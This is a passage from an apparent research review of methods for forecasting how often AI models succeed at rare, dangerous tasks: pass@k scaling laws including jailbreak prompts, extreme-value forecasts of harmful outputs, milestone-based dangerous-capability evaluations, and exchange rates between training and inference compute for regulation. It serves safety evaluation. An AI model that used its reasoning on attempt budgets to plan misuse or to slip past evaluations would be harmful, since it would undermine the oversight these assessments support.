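Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this idea to explain a puzzle. On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Yet researchers had found that the average over many tasks often improves much more slowly, following a power law:

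−log *S*(*k*) ≈ *ak*^(−*b*).

The power law arises because a small share of tasks have tiny success rates, and after many attempts these are almost the only ones left unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that it holds for a large number of attempts *k* if *f*(*p*), the distribution of single-attempt success rates across tasks, is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero. They found this pattern for the open-weight Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and for leading models on 159 prompts meant to get past their safeguards. The exception was a small Llama model whose safeguards failed on every prompt within the attempts allowed, so it had no very hard prompts to slow the rise in its average success rate.

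The usual way to predict the exponent *b* is to plot −log *S*(*k*) against *k* on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted the distribution of success rates and calculated the curve from that. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their relative error was about a tenth as large, and they needed between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the compute to reach the same accuracy. Both results concern error in the exponent, but a developer needs to know the error in the predicted success rate.

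Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues measured that error and improved the method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). They point out that a straight-line fit treats the estimates for 1, 2, 3 and more attempts as separate evidence, although they all come from the same samples. In their tests, such fits often predicted success rates above 100%. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts tasks into bins by success rate, tended to underestimate success at large numbers of attempts.

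Kazdan and colleagues fit the beta distribution directly to the counts. If a model succeeds *s* times in *n* attempts at a task, the probability of that result is

C(*n*, *s*) × B(*s* + *α*, *n* − *s* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to arrange the successes and B is the beta function. They choose the *α* and *β* that make the results for all the tasks together most probable. They also spend each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks determine what happens at large budgets.

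The researchers tested their predictions on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and getting past safeguards. They predicted success with 10 to 1,000 attempts per problem from an average of 1 to 100. Their method was the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

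On one synthetic suite of 64 problems, Kazdan and colleagues used 256 attempts in total to predict success with 1,000 attempts per problem. The typical error was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the binned method with attempts divided equally. But success rates in that suite were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so a model would solve almost every problem within 1,000 attempts. Success would be much harder to predict on a suite of dangerous tasks that the model nearly always fails.

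A beta distribution also assumes that no task is impossible, so it predicts that the model will eventually solve everything. In another synthetic suite, Kazdan and colleagues gave half the problems a 30% success rate and made the rest impossible, so no number of attempts could solve more than 50% of them. With few attempts per problem, the method overestimated success because there was too little data to separate impossible problems from hard ones. Focusing attempts on the unsolved problems greatly reduced the error. Even after 10,000 failures, however, a problem could be impossible or could have a success rate of 1 in 100,000.

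### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A developer may instead want to know whether any of a very large number of prompts will produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approach this through extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate, for example, the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Their method has four steps:

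1. Collect a few hundred prompts and estimate the probability *p* that each one produces the harmful answer, even if it is tiny.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the most dangerous one in 100,000.

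If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, the straight line implies

−log *Q*(*n*) = *Cn*^(−*c*).

Suppose one prompt in 100 produces the harmful answer at least once in a million tries, and one prompt in 1,000 does so at least once in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the number of tries has fallen from 10^6 to 10^4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 produces the harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore predict harmful answers before observing any.

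Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, mostly by calculating the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict this probability for the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

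Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In a test that used 1,000 prompts to predict the chance of at least one harmful answer across up to 500,000 prompts, forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, and they assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts. That assumption fails if a misuser changes tactics after each refusal. The method also predicts the effect of sending more prompts, not of running an agent for longer, and producing a harmful sentence is far short of completing an attack.

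### Breaking a task into milestones

When a model never completes a long task, an evaluator can measure each part separately. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this in 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed all the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

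*P*(task) = *P*(milestone 1) × *P*(milestone 2, given 1) × … × *P*(milestone *m*, given *m* − 1).

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* gives an example of a task with two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20. An agent completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average, so 100 attempts will all fail 78% of the time. About 95 of the 100 attempts end at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. If the evaluator instead tests each milestone separately 100 times, for roughly the same compute, the estimate of the whole task's success rate has a variance 9.5 times lower.

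The formula assumes that the agent must pass every milestone in the given order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested what happens when an agent can succeed without doing so. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo on ten tasks, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The milestone estimates were consistent with the true success rate on nine tasks when they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer, the estimates were significantly wrong on seven of the ten tasks, and generally too low.

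The predictions were too low because the agents found routes that the evaluators hadn't planned for. One agent solved a problem in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour, and agents could sometimes skip a step by guessing its answer. This matters for cyberattacks because a hacker who finds an unexpected way into a network doesn't need to complete the steps the evaluator planned. The method works better for tasks with only one sensible order, such as downloading software, creating a Bitcoin wallet and then generating an address.

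The estimate also depends on the solution each milestone starts from. On one task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and starting the second from their poor solutions gave an estimate that was too low. Starting from a solution written by a person gave 4.3%, when the true rate was 1%. All ten tasks were easy enough to check with 100 complete runs, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate milestone estimates are for an attack that succeeds once in a million attempts.

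Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for milestones that the agent never passed. The agent proposes several possible next actions, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number *i*, the method counts this as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help. Adding up the bits over all the steps and converting them to a probability gives

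*P*(task) ≈ 1/[*i*₁(*i*₁ + 1)] × 1/[*i*₂(*i*₂ + 1)] × ….

Even if the expert always picks the model's top choice, each step halves the estimate. A model that would complete 20 simple steps almost every time therefore gets an estimated success rate of about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. The amount of expert help may still be a useful sign of how far a model is from success, but a developer shouldn't use it as a probability.

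### How much progress a failure erases

Milestone results alone also don't show what a misuser could achieve with many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a task has *m* milestones and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability *p*. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is about *Bp*^*m*. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about (*Bp*)^*m*/*m*!, as long as *Bp* is also small.

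They applied this analysis to one of the tasks from Phuong and colleagues, in which agents built on Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If every failure erases all progress and the analysis's other assumptions hold, those 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same data support the 1% limit for only ten attempts.

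The results are consistent with a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, 169 attempts give the agent about a 1% chance of finishing if every failure sends it back to the start, but more than a 99.9% chance if it keeps its progress. In a real network, a hacker keeps most of their progress after a failed step if they stay connected, but may lose all of it if the defenders throw them out. An evaluator has to decide which case is realistic before drawing conclusions about a misuser's budget from failed milestones.

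### Predicting success on longer tasks

Another approach extrapolates from short tasks to long ones. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its success rate on a task of length *h* is then

*P*(*h*) = 2^(−*h*/*H*),

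where *H* is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. The idea is that longer tasks contain more steps, any of which can ruin the attempt.

The constant-failure-rate model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of the data, found 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts.

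Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which in terms of the 50% horizon is

*P*(*h*) = 2^(−(*h*/*H*)^*κ*).

If *κ* is 1, this is Ord's model, in which the failure rate is constant. Lower values mean that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord now accepts that the failure rate probably isn't constant. A falling rate would also mean that agents reach 99% reliability only on tasks even shorter than the original model implied.

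For a danger assessment, the difference matters most on long tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 0.4% of eight-hour tasks under the constant failure rate, about 5% under the Weibull curve with *κ* at 0.7, and 11% under the logistic curve that METR uses if its slope parameter *β* is 1. All three curves give the agent a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks. If a misuser makes 50 independent attempts at one eight-hour attack with these success rates, the chance of at least one success is 18% under the constant failure rate, 93% under the Weibull curve and over 99% under the logistic curve.

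*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curve isn't enough to tell why the failure rate appears to fall. An agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, but the same curve would appear if each task had its own constant failure rate and some tasks were easier than others. If the agent succeeds on 5% of eight-hour tasks because it always solves one in twenty and never solves the rest, giving it 50 attempts at the rest won't help. Running the same tasks repeatedly can distinguish the two explanations.

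Ord and Hamilton fitted their curves to existing METR results. A good fit shows which curve best describes those results, but it doesn't show how large the error would be on tasks longer than any in the data.

### Extending a curve to larger token budgets

The most direct way to forecast success at an untested token budget is to fit a curve to the results at several tested budgets and extend it. The simplest choice is a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, which matches AISI's results up to 50 million tokens. This choice also has some theoretical support. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a search through a network of skills and derives that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

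Since a straight line eventually passes 100%, an evaluator might prefer an S-shaped curve:

*S*(*t*) = *c* / (1 + exp(−*g*(log₂ *t* − *m*))).

Here *t* is the token budget, *c* is the ceiling where success levels off, *g* sets the steepness and *m* is the midpoint. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a similar curve that researchers use to predict a model's task accuracy from its prediction error in training.

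Predictions for untested budgets can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data. If a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, those results fit a straight line, an S-curve that rises to 100% and an S-curve that levels off at 40%.

| Token budget | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
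| 10 million | 17% | 13% | 16% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 200 million | 41% | 51% | 37% |
| 1 billion | 53% | 75% | 39% |

At 1 billion tokens, the predictions range from 39% to 75%. At 10 million tokens they differ by only about 4 points, so results at that budget would hardly help to choose between the curves. One pass through AISI's capture-the-flag suite consists of 355 runs, and with that many runs, chance alone typically moves a result by about 2 points. The evaluator could easily miss a plateau just beyond the largest budget tested.

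AISI considers it an open question whether runs at lower budgets can predict performance at high ones. In *More compute, more capability*, it said it was developing methods for making such predictions, but it had not yet published any or reported how accurate its forecasts were. A second paper, which breaks capability curves down into their causes, was still forthcoming.

Evaluators can test such a method on runs they already have. With a set of 50-million-token runs, an evaluator can hide everything after 5 million tokens, fit each curve to the rest and compare its prediction with what happened. If a method can't predict the effect of this tenfold increase, there is little reason to trust its predictions for a hundredfold one. The shortened runs aren't quite the same as runs with a 5-million-token budget, because the agent knew it had more tokens, but the test requires no new runs. It would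 also show whether any method could have predicted the roughly 8% of AISI's tasks that models first solved with more than 10 million tokens.

### What can break a forecast

Most of these methods assume that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same. If a faulty tool causes 100 failures, the 3% limit applies only to the model with that faulty tool. A shared cause can also make it wrong to multiply the success rates of separate milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden condition determines whether all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. Suppose the condition holds 10% of the time. An evaluator who measures two milestones separately finds 10% for each and multiplies them to get 1%, but an agent that needs both succeeds 10% of the time because both depend on the same condition.

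Attempts also differ from one another when an agent learns from its failures. Kazdan and colleagues exclude agents that reflect on their mistakes or repair code after seeing it fail, as many current agents do. Wei and colleagues let an agent rewrite its own instructions, and a forecast that assumed the agent stayed the same between attempts would have been too low.

A new scaffold can change the whole curve, and a forecast fitted to a false plateau only predicts how the model performs under the limits that caused the plateau. Evaluators can't account for a scaffold that nobody has written yet, but they should at least repeat the forecast with more than one existing scaffold and see how much the prediction changes.

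Forecasts are least reliable when long runs can do what short ones can't. One example is AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, which takes 30 million tokens to complete. An evaluator who made 1,000 separate runs of 10 million tokens each would probably see no completions and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the success rate was below 0.3%. That would be correct for runs of that length. But Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and those ten attempts together could use at most a tenth as many tokens as the 1,000 short runs.

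For tasks like this, a few long runs are more useful than a forecast from many short ones. An evaluator who can do only short runs should extrapolate the number of steps completed rather than the success rate, which may be zero at every budget tested.

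## Exchange rates between training compute and inference compute

Evaluators can also judge a larger inference budget by how much extra training would have improved the model by the same amount. Developers and regulators often use training compute, the computation used to build a model, to decide which models need close scrutiny. If using ten times as many tokens improves a model as much as five times the training compute, the model can be considerably more capable for a user willing to wait for those tokens than its training compute suggests.

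### Equal-capability curves

Within limits, a model trained with less compute can match one trained with more by using more inference compute. Suppose one model scores 60% on a test using 1 million tokens, and another, trained with a tenth as much compute, needs 25 million tokens to get the same score. An equal-capability curve joins all the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same score.

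In the middle of the curve, a simple approximation may be good enough. If the score *S* rises by *u* points with each tenfold increase in training compute *C*, and by *v* points with each tenfold increase in inference compute *t*, then

*S* = *a* + *u* log₁₀ *C* + *v* log₁₀ *t*.

A model trained with a tenth as much compute scores *u* points lower, and needs *u*/*v* extra orders of magnitude of inference to make up the difference. This ratio is the exchange rate, *r*. In the example it is 1.4, because 25 is about 10^1.4. To convert between the two kinds of compute,

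inference multiple = (training multiple)^*r*, and
training multiple = (inference multiple)^(1/*r*).

The higher the rate, the worse inference is as a substitute for training.

Training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other only within a limited range. A less-trained model eventually stops improving however many tokens it gets, and even a very well-trained model needs some minimum amount of inference to do a task. The curve of training compute against inference compute at a given level of performance is therefore roughly L-shaped. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the range over which the two can be exchanged often spans a few orders of magnitude.

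The range can also be much shorter. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with a model of the same size trained in step-by-step reasoning. The chat model couldn't match the reasoning model even with 256 samples. Since the two models are the same size, the result suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the amount.

### The first estimates

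The oldest of these estimates comes from Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from them. Jones saved copies of the networks at many stages of training, varied the search size from 1 to 512 positions, and rated the players by their results against one another.

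On the largest board, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search, a rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude of search per order of magnitude of training. Training could replace no more search once the search had shrunk to a single position. A search of 512 positions is 2.7 orders of magnitude larger than that, so at this rate it could replace at most about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training, or a factor of about 200. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. He attributes this to search having to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

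Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the idea to language models in 2023. They compared several techniques, including drawing more samples and having the model reason step by step, and estimated that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that no single figure applies in general, because techniques and fields vary so much.

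### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can use the same idea to measure any improvement to a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate an improvement's compute-equivalent gain as follows:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a scaffold, and measure the score again.
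3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

If the improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5. Some needed no extra inference. On factual and mathematical questions, Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute. Other improvements did need extra inference, and the table gives the exchange rates they imply.

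| Improvement | Inference compared with before | Compute-equivalent gain | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, many tests | 10 times | Over 9 | 1.0 |
| More samples, competition programming | 1,000 times | Over 100 | 1.5 |
| Rating 100 answers with a trained verifier, mathematics | 200 times | Over 26 | 1.6 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions, short programming tasks | 80 times | Over 10 | 1.9 |

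The gains are lower bounds, because in each case the improved model beat a larger one by an unknown margin. The true rates could therefore be lower than those in the table. The exception is the first row, where Davidson and colleagues think they overestimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning because the large model had too little training for its size.

The rate also depends on whether inference is measured in samples or in computation. In the second row, a model with 284 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) drew a million samples per problem and beat a model with 8.7 billion parameters that drew 1,000. If the computation per sample is proportional to a model's size, each of the larger model's samples took about 31 times as much computation, so the smaller model used only about 33 times as much inference compute in total. Measuring computation instead of samples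 lowers the rate from 1.5 to about 0.75.

A compute-equivalent gain can be large just because extra training barely helps on that test, even if the improvement isn't useful. Davidson and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose tests that favor their own methods, and that the measure can lose its meaning for agents. A model without a scaffold can't run code however much it is trained, so there is no *C*′ to compare with.

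### Estimates from reasoning models

In late 2024, developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this training raised scores on three mathematics and science tests by as much as using about 10 times the training compute would have. The paper fits an S-shaped curve relating training compute to scores within one family of models, then uses the curve to convert a reasoning model's score into training compute. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times the training compute.

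For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to the model's training and half to its longer reasoning. Since gains multiply, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3. The longer reasoning used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which implies a rate of 2 to 2.6. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an earlier model with reasoning training added, and because the data are consistent with a total gain of a factor of 1 to 100.

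The rate also depends on what kind of training the inference replaces. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* separates pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. On a mathematics test, OpenAI's charts show o1 rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning is therefore worth only about three times as much inference, a rate of 0.5. For pre-training, Ord uses a rate of 1.5, based on the estimates from 2021 and 2023, compared with the 1.18 that Jones measured. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but calls the data on reinforcement learning limited.

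The most recent estimate, from Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), combines published test results with estimates of each model's training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and found how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

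Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude. But his token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.16 orders, so the rate calculated from them is lower than the one he gives. Both figures are within the 2023 range of one to two orders. He acknowledges that most training figures for closed models are estimates, and that a token takes more computation in some models than in others. If the better-trained models were about three times as large, the others would use 14 times as many tokens but less than five times as much computation.

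These rates describe how much inference compute can replace training compute, not which is the better use of compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared reasoning models with larger ordinary models at equal compute. For a given amount of training compute, no reasoning model matched the larger ordinary model, though the gap narrowed as training compute grew. The reasoning models' answers were 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. On open-ended questions, the reasoning models came close to the best results for a given amount of inference compute.

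### Converting budgets into training

At an exchange rate of 1.4, a model needs about 7 times (4^1.4) as much inference compute to match one trained with 4 times as much compute. Some developers have set fourfold safety margins in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

The same exchange rate also converts inference compute into training compute. In AISI and Irregular's study, newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times those typical in the field. At that rate, 10 times the budget is equivalent to 10^(1/1.4), or about 5, times as much training compute, and 50 times the budget is equivalent to about 16 times as much. A tester who used the typical budget would then underestimate a newer model as much as if they had tested one trained with a fifth to a sixteenth of the compute.

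The results depend heavily on the rate.

| Exchange rate | Inference equal to 4 times the training | Training equal to 10 times the inference | Training equal to 50 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 10 times | 50 times |
| 1.16 | 5 times | 7 times | 29 times |
| 1.4 | 7 times | 5 times | 16 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 3 times | 7 times |

Even within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave, the training equivalent of a 50-fold larger budget varies from 7 to 50.

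### Why cyber agents may not follow these rates

This conversion applies a rate from question-answering tests to agents that carry out cyberattacks, and nobody has measured the rate for those agents directly. Measuring it would require cyber tests on models that differ only in training compute. AISI's results show how much each doubling of the token budget adds, but the newer models it tested also differ from the older ones in their training methods.

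A constant exchange rate holds only if extra tokens help a less-trained model as much as a better-trained one. On AISI's cyber tasks, newer models improve faster with extra tokens, so an older model would need an ever larger multiple of a newer model's tokens to keep up. On the 20-hour simulated attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached its limit early, and would probably not have matched Mythos Preview even with more tokens.

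Ruiloba Portilla found the same problem in two models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model had the advantage on harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks. These results suggest the opposite for a less-trained model, because it gains least on those tasks.

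Redwood Research points out that long tasks also take many tokens even for a model that is good at them. At a rate of 1.4, raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens is equivalent to using five times as much training compute. But a model trained with five times as much compute might still run out of tokens at 10 million on the 20-hour attack, which no model in AISI's tests completed with fewer than 30 million.

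Other features of hacking could make inference a better substitute for training than it is on question-answering tests. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that where outputs are easy to check and failures do little harm, six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace three of training compute. That rate, two orders of inference per order of training, is worse than 1.4 but holds over a far longer range. They named hacking as a possible example. An attacker comes close to meeting their conditions when working on a copy of the target's software, but not when working inside a monitored network.

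The few comparisons on agent tasks do little to settle the question. Ord found that OpenAI's o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score on SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software problems. That would fit a rate of 0.5 if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but Ord infers the tenfold difference from the pattern itself.

*When Agents Slow Down* compared four models from the Qwen3.5 family on a task of packing irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The weakest model needed nearly 100 times as many tokens to match the largest model's performance at 500,000 tokens. The largest model also improved with more tokens, and at 50 million it was still about 250 rating points ahead of the weakest, or roughly four-to-one odds in its favor in a comparison. The experiment shows that a better model can stay ahead when both get the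 same large budget, but it doesn't give an exchange rate because it varied the model rather than its training compute.

### The dispute over training-compute thresholds

Regulators use training compute to decide which models face extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one for the company's revenue. These rules depend on training compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do.

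Toby Ord challenged that assumption in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He suggested a rule of thumb in which each order of magnitude of inference counts as 0.7 orders of pre-training. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference would perform like one trained with almost 10^27, so a model below both thresholds could match one above both. Someone who cares about a few important tasks could pay for that much inference on those alone.

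Ord accepted that many techniques stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase, but argued that companies were raising the limit quickly. His evidence was that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. But those are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could make good use of such a wide range of budgets.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) presents a later, more cautious version of the argument. It says that inference complicates training thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean that regulators should abandon them, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. It also says that inference makes more models capable enough to be worth stealing, because a thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good results on only a few tasks. Ord suggests that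 regulators could rely more on capability tests with large inference budgets. The EU's law would allow this, because its AI Office can designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, but SB 53 would not.

*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, gives the real example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. R1 was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's training-compute threshold. This shows that a model below the threshold can match a leading one. It is weaker evidence that inference compute replaced training compute, because both models reason at length and DeepSeek may have used its training compute more efficiently.

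Ruiloba Portilla replies to Ord that inference has diminishing returns. In every half-year of releases he examined, scores levelled off as token use rose, and models with more training scored higher at any given level of token use. If both patterns hold, a model's training compute limits the score it can reach with more inference. The two nearly agree on the exchange rate, since 0.7 orders of magnitude of training per order of inference is the same as about 1.4 orders of inference per order of training. They disagree about how far inference can substitute for training, and Ruiloba Portilla has evidence that, on these tests, the substitution stops well short of Ord's example.

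That evidence has three main weaknesses. The curves join the best models at each level of token use, so they mostly compare different models and can't show where any one of them would stop improving. The tests cover science, mathematics and other academic subjects, and reasoning over long documents, rather than tasks like AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling, and a misuser with a reliable way to check answers might use most of a large budget on it. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this gap and finds that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time.

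Ord's other argument, that developers can use inference to train better models, is harder to answer. A developer runs a model with a large inference budget, trains a new model to produce the same results directly, and then repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and its final network played at a professional level without search. If this works for language models, a model might need only a small budget to carry out an attack that required an enormous one from its predecessor. Ruiloba Portilla thinks falling inference costs make this more feasible, though he has no direct evidence that companies are doing it. As Ord notes, inference used this way counts towards the EU's training threshold, so it could push a model over that threshold. The rules apply only once the company puts the model on the EU market.

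How much Ord's original argument matters depends on what a threshold is for. Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that training compute still ranks models roughly, which is enough for a regulator deciding which ones to examine first. But a regulator who treats every model below the threshold as safe needs to know the most that inference could add, and neither author has established that for agents. Ruiloba Portilla was responding to a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At a rate of 1.4, a model just below that limit with 100 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, if the exchange rate holds that far. He defends training thresholds but agrees that governments should allow for such jumps when setting them.

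## How large a budget an assessment should grant

A government that wants to allow for such jumps, or a developer about to test a model, must choose a budget. There are four main ways to set one. An assessment can give the model as much compute as an ordinary customer gets, as much as the relevant misuser could spend, enough that the model's success rate stops rising, or as much as a misuser would spend before another route to the same harm became cheaper.

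### Four standards

The budget of the product as shipped includes its rate limits, standard tools and safeguards. Outside evaluators without early access have to use this budget. A test with this budget shows what customers can do on release day, but not what they will do after someone writes a better scaffold or finds a way around the safeguards.

The European Union's Code of Practice sets a higher standard in Appendix 3.2. Developers that sign the Code must test a model with elicitation capabilities that at least match those of the misusers in each risk scenario. Their tests must also match how they expect customers to use the model, including with similar scaffolds and tools. The test budget should therefore be at least as large as both the misuser's and the product's. The appendix also requires state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities,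 such as adjusting inference compute.

But the appendix gives no figure, and "elicitation capabilities" could mean a misuser's skill, money or both. A developer that expects a talented attacker with \$500 could defend a small budget. The ambiguity matters more now that regulators can enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. The European Commission has been able to demand information and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code lets developers use a change in inference compute as a trigger for new tests.

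The Code's exemption from outside evaluation for "similarly safe" models could weaken this standard, because the exemption depends partly on light-weight benchmark scores. Two models can tie on short tasks and differ widely on a 50-million-token attack. The Code rules out the exemption if the developer knows of a difference likely to raise the risk, but a developer that has never run the longer test may not know of one.

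AISI favours raising the budget until the results stop changing. It argues that policymakers need to know the ceiling of a model's ability, not its score at one fixed budget. AISI's "minimum informative budget" is the point at which the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. Results can still improve beyond that point, because the model may solve the same tasks more reliably. An evaluator who waits for a plateau may need another rule for when to stop, since success on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens.

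Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes that evaluators plot performance against compute and that developers update their preparedness frameworks to cover "realistic high-compute use". "Realistic" implies a limit below the most that anyone could spend.

The last standard sets such a limit by capping the budget at the cost of hiring a hacker, buying stolen access or doing the work by hand. Irregular's work on the cost of attacks comes closest to this standard, but it compares that cost with what attackers can afford, not with the price of their alternatives.

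### What one success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low success rate can hide an affordable attack. If each run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is

*E* = *c*/*p*.

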